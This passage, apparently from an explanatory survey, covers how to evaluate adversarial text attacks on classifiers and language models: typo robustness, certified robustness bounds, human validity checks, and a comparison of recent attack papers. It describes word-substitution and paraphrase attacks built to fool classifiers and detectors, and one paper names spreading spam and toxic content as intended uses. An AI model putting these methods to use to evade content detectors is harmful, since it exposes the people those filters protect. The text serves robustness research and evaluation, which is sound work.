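Language models also performed better with MulTypo's mistakes than with random ones, perhaps because their training data contained similar typos. Tests with arbitrary misspellings may therefore exaggerate the problem. But natural typos in about 10 percent of words still lowered the instruction-tuned Qwen models' average score on a reading test from just over 50 to about 45, though their average on a sentence-pair task hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues tested only open models with up to about 13 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

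Which typos are natural also depends on how people enter text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points to mistakes caused by the software people use to type Japanese, and to an earlier Chinese test based on errors in pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. Zhu and colleagues instead replaced Chinese characters with ones that had nearby numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. This lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on school maths from 94 to 64 percent. But people don't type Chinese by choosing Unicode numbers, so the drop is weak evidence of how real users' typos would affect the model.

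### Easy questions, asked again and again

The most capable models of late 2026 still make mistakes on easy questions, but wording explains only some of these mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original question and three variants that require the same skill. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each, these five averaged 86 percent.

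Much of this fall is simple arithmetic, since a model now needs 16 correct answers in a row. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had an average chance of 93.8 percent of answering a question correctly four times. If failures on the four questions were independent, its chance of passing a group would be about

0.938⁴ ≈ 0.77,

or 77 percent. Its actual result was 80.5 percent. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong with exactly the same wording.

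Images caused many of the failures. The nine best models passed 83 to 97 percent of the text-only groups but only 64 to 89 percent of those with images. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, made up 73 percent of wrong answers across all 18 models. The 86 percent average therefore doesn't measure how well models cope with changes in wording.

Even the text-only results don't isolate the effect of wording, because a variant may have a different correct answer as well as renamed people or reordered clauses. Overall, the variants were no harder than the originals, but in some groups one version was much harder than the rest. In a group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three questions combined.

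The error rates also don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they weren't targeting those models in particular, but they still selected the kind of question that models get wrong.

In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed a crucial detail. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, because the small change alters the correct answer but not the model's. An attack that requires the correct answer to stay the same can't find this kind of error.

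## How should a textual attack be evaluated?

An attack's success rate can show that a model is weak, but not that it is robust. Each valid adversarial example demonstrates one failure. If an attack finds none, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed an alteration that would have fooled it.

### What a success rate proves

Among the texts that a model first classifies correctly, call a text vulnerable if at least one permitted and valid alteration makes the model err. Then

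share of texts with a valid example found ≤ share of vulnerable texts.

The left-hand side is the success rate counting only valid examples, which is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability under the stated rules. The ordinary success rate gives no such bound, because it also counts invalid examples.

The true share can be much higher than the bound, because no practical search tries every combination of replacements. If ten words in a sentence each have five permitted replacements, the sentence has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible versions. An attack limited to 1,000 queries tests almost none of them.

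Different attacks also miss different examples. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) ran three attacks in sequence, returning to the original text each time one failed. The sequence fooled WordCNN, a small neural network, on 52.3 percent of SST-2 sentences, compared with 36.5 percent for the best single attack with the same 1,000 queries. The gain against DistilBERT was only one percentage point, from 43.8 to 44.8 percent. Nobody checked whether the altered sentences kept their meaning, so some of these successes may come from permitted changes that altered it.

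A failed search proves robustness only if it covered every permitted change. Certified robustness provides that kind of proof. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both define a set of replacements for each word and aim to prove that

F(x′) = F(x) = y for every combination x′ of those replacements.

To avoid trying each combination, a certification method can calculate how far the model's output could possibly move. The calculation is usually cautious, so a text without a certificate may still be safe. If the certificate covers every valid change, the vulnerable share lies between two limits:

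share with a valid example found ≤ share vulnerable ≤ 1 − share certified.

For instance, if an attack finds valid adversarial examples for 30 of 100 texts and a method certifies 45 others as robust, between 30 and 55 of the texts are vulnerable.

*CluCERT* (2025) builds on another method, randomised smoothing, in which a classifier votes on many random fragments of a text. Suppose each fragment keeps 5 words of a 20-word sentence, and an attacker has changed 2 words. The chance that a fragment contains neither changed word is

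C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) ≈ 0.55,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In those cases the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack, so the vote can shift by at most 45 percentage points. An answer with more than 95 percent of the votes must keep its majority. The price is that the classifier has to run many times on each text and judge it from a quarter of its words.

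A certificate is also only as realistic as the changes it covers. The first two methods take their replacements from the nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, and few of these are synonyms. Their certificates can therefore cover many sentences that nobody would write and still leave out typos, insertions and paraphrases. The basic smoothing argument instead allows any replacement, so it may guarantee that a review keeps its positive label after "good" becomes "bad", even though that label would then be wrong.

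### An early framework

In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate attacks and tested it on six of them, using classifiers for Yelp and movie reviews as targets. They tuned the attacks to similar strength before comparing the texts. On Yelp, for example, they examined the changes each attack needed to lower the classifier's accuracy to about 90, 80 or 70 percent. Otherwise, an attack could score well on quality just by changing very little and rarely fooling the classifier.

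The quality of the adversarial text fell as the attacks grew stronger. With the gradient-based attack HotFlip, sentence similarity was 66.5 out of 100 when the attack reduced one classifier's accuracy to 92.5 percent, and 38.1 when it reduced accuracy to 75.3 percent.

Xu and colleagues measured word overlap and fluency only on texts that had fooled the classifier, because an attack that failed and returned the original text would otherwise get a perfect score. They also tested their automatic measures first, and dropped a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences because it rated some "word-salad-like" texts as very acceptable.

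The human check covered the three best attacks at two strengths, with 50 examples drawn from each combination. Crowd workers saw the original and altered texts when judging whether one was a good paraphrase of the other, but only the altered text when judging its naturalness and sentiment. They could answer "Cannot tell" about the sentiment, so they didn't have to guess. Workers also rated 50 unaltered reviews as a baseline, and had to get at least 80 percent of the control questions right.

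Xu and colleagues concluded that all the attacks gained strength partly by changing the sentiment, which they described as a way to "cheat". The study has two weaknesses as a model for other evaluations. It reports the answers to each question separately, so it doesn't show how many texts were good in every respect. It also tested BERT only on texts made to fool older kinds of network. TextFooler's texts fooled BERT least often, probably because TextFooler had moved them only just past the decision boundary of the classifier it was attacking. BERT's good result on those texts is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare if TextFooler attacked it directly.

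### A procedure

The evidence from this and later studies supports the following order of work.

1. State what the attack is for and who will read the text. The answer determines what counts as valid. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a detector of malicious web requests, for which an altered request is useful only if a server can still process it and it still does harm. BERT-Attack's altered requests had similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 on two datasets, but the paper warns that such scores guarantee neither condition.

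2. Fix the constraints before comparing search methods, since looser constraints can make a worse search look better. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends thresholds based on human ratings. Because people will disagree about the right threshold, it is best to report results for several. The attacks should also have the same access to the victim. An attack that uses gradients may need few queries, but it gets far more information than one that sees only labels.

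3. Apply the validity check during the search, and have a different judge assess the final texts.

4. Draw a random sample of the successful texts, mix it with originals, and have readers judge the validity and naturalness of the same examples. Readers should judge naturalness before they see the original version. The human check in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) used random, blind order, so the three annotators did not know which method had produced a sentence. They rated only the quality of the language, though.

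5. Report the readers' verdicts on the originals, their agreement with each other, and the number of queries. *FLUKE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The query count should include any preparation that uses the victim model. Guo and colleagues do this for LBA, counting the queries that produce its first rough version as well as those that improve it.

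6. Test any detector with an attack that takes it into account, and not only with ready-made examples.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests an attack on a classifier using 1,000 sentences. The classifier labels 900 correctly before the attack, and the attack flips 720 of those labels, so the success rate is 720/900, or 80 percent.

The researcher draws 200 of the 720 flipped sentences at random and has people judge them.

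| | Natural | Not natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not valid | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Only 80 of the 200, or 40 percent, are both valid and natural. The revised success rate is therefore

0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32,

or 32 percent. If we count only these successes, the classifier's after-attack accuracy is about 61 percent instead of 18.

Because people judged only a sample, the estimate has a margin of error. A 95 percent interval is roughly

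0.80 × (0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200)),

which runs from about 27 to 37 percent. With 50 rated sentences, a common number in attack papers, the same result would have an interval from about 21 to 43 percent. Two attacks would then have to differ a great deal before anyone could tell which was better. The interval also assumes that the readers' verdicts are right, so it leaves out any error from careless or unusually strict readers.

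Suppose the researcher had published only the totals: 60 percent of the sentences were valid and 50 percent were natural. A reader who multiplied the two would underestimate the share that were both, at 30 percent, and the revised success rate, at 24 percent. Multiplying assumes that validity and naturalness are unrelated, but in this example they go together, as they might if a badly chosen word tends to spoil both.

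The error can also go the other way. Some attacks produce awkward sentences that keep their meaning and fluent ones that lose it. If only 40 of the 200 sentences were both valid and natural, there could still be 120 valid sentences and 100 natural ones, but the revised rate would be 16 percent. From the totals alone, we know only that between 20 and 100 sentences meet both conditions, so the revised rate could be from 8 to 40 percent.

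Published results have the same gap. Guo and colleagues report separate GPT-4o results for the labels and the clarity of LBA's altered MR sentences, so the share that passed both tests could be anywhere from 4 to 38 percent. They could report the exact share by counting the sentences that passed both, since they already have the answers for each sentence.

### What recent papers report

The table below compares the main results of five papers, including *OASIS* and the LBA paper. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) has GPT-2 rewrite the second half of a text without querying the victim. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prepares altered texts on several other classifiers, then tries up to ten on the victim. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) asks a large language model how sure it is of its answer and uses the replies to guide word swaps.

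| Paper | Limits on an accepted change | Queries to the victim | What people judged | Did people judge originals too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (OASIS) | At most 10% of words; similarity at least 0.9 | At most 1,000 | Nothing | – |
| Liu and colleagues (SEP-Attack) | At most 15% of words | 10, against 100 for attacks that search on the victim | Nothing | – |
| Formento and colleagues | Similarity at least 0.84 | Averages reported | Nothing | – |
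| Guo and colleagues (LBA) | No minimum quality | Same limit for each attack | Label | No |
| Na and colleagues (Q-faker) | Keeps the first half of the text | None, against 10 for most rivals | Label, meaning and naturalness | Yes, for label and naturalness |

All five papers report how often the attack succeeded and how many queries it used or was allowed to use, but in three of them nobody read the resulting texts. Older work shows a similar pattern, though five papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

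The automatic limits don't make up for that. OASIS accepted a sentence that begins "coldly are now two signs that", which had passed a similarity check that many attacks would fail. SEP-Attack fooled BERT on 99.1 percent of IMDB reviews. It can replace up to 15 percent of the words, or about 32 in a review of average length. Its published examples include a restaurant review in which "great" pho became "whopping" pho, and a movie review in which "good" performances became "adequate".

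Formento and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the model's label and the altered text is similar enough to the original. In their main example, a positive review calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and Llama 3 changed its answer to negative when the phrase became "a blithely serious heed at young women". They treat the altered review as still positive, but "refreshingly" expressed much of the praise, and a reader might well be unsure whether the new version is positive. Asking a few people to label it would settle the question.

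Guo and colleagues, much like Xu and colleagues, compare attacks of equal strength. All the label-only attacks in the study start from the same rough examples, so they have the same success rate, and the study compares how much each can improve the text. At the smallest query limit, LBA's final MR sentences had 14 percent of their words changed, against 22 to 31 percent for the other attacks. This is a fair test of the search, but a success rate that sets no minimum quality for the text still can't serve as a lower bound on BERT's real failures.

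Na and colleagues come closest to the full procedure. They name intended uses for their attack, including spreading spam and toxic content, and they had four people judge 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. For the dataset of sensitive information, the judges chose the right label for 84 percent of the originals and 82 percent of the altered versions. They rated the altered versions slightly more natural, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.93, perhaps because GPT-2's text is tidier than the messages it replaced.

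But the ratings are separate averages, with no measure of agreement, so they don't show how many texts were both valid and natural. Evaluation also depends on what the detector is for. In one published example, the original sentence reveals that two people "were part of enrons office of the chairman", while Q-faker's version says only that they belonged to "the same enrons group". A detector meant to stop leaks may be right to let the second sentence through, because it omits the more specific information.

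Query budgets can be hard to compare even within one paper. Chen and colleagues report that an attack called HQAAttack succeeded on 55.8 percent of texts from a Yahoo dataset against a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5. A sequence that tried HQAAttack and then two other attacks succeeded on only 49.5 percent. Adding attacks should not lower the success rate, apart from random variation, so the two tests probably differed in their rules or in how they divided the queries.

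Of the five, only Na and colleagues tested whether a separate detector would notice the altered texts. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 51.8 out of 100 for Q-faker and 82.1 for BERT-Attack. They do not appear to have adapted Q-faker to this detector, which makes its result more impressive. BERT-Attack's higher score shows only that the detector recognises the attack's usual output.

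The most useful missing figure is the share of successful adversarial texts that readers find both valid and natural, and measuring it needn't cost much. *FLUKE* paid its annotators 12 euros an hour. If each judgement takes half a minute, three people could rate 200 altered texts and 200 originals in a total of about ten hours, for roughly 120 euros.
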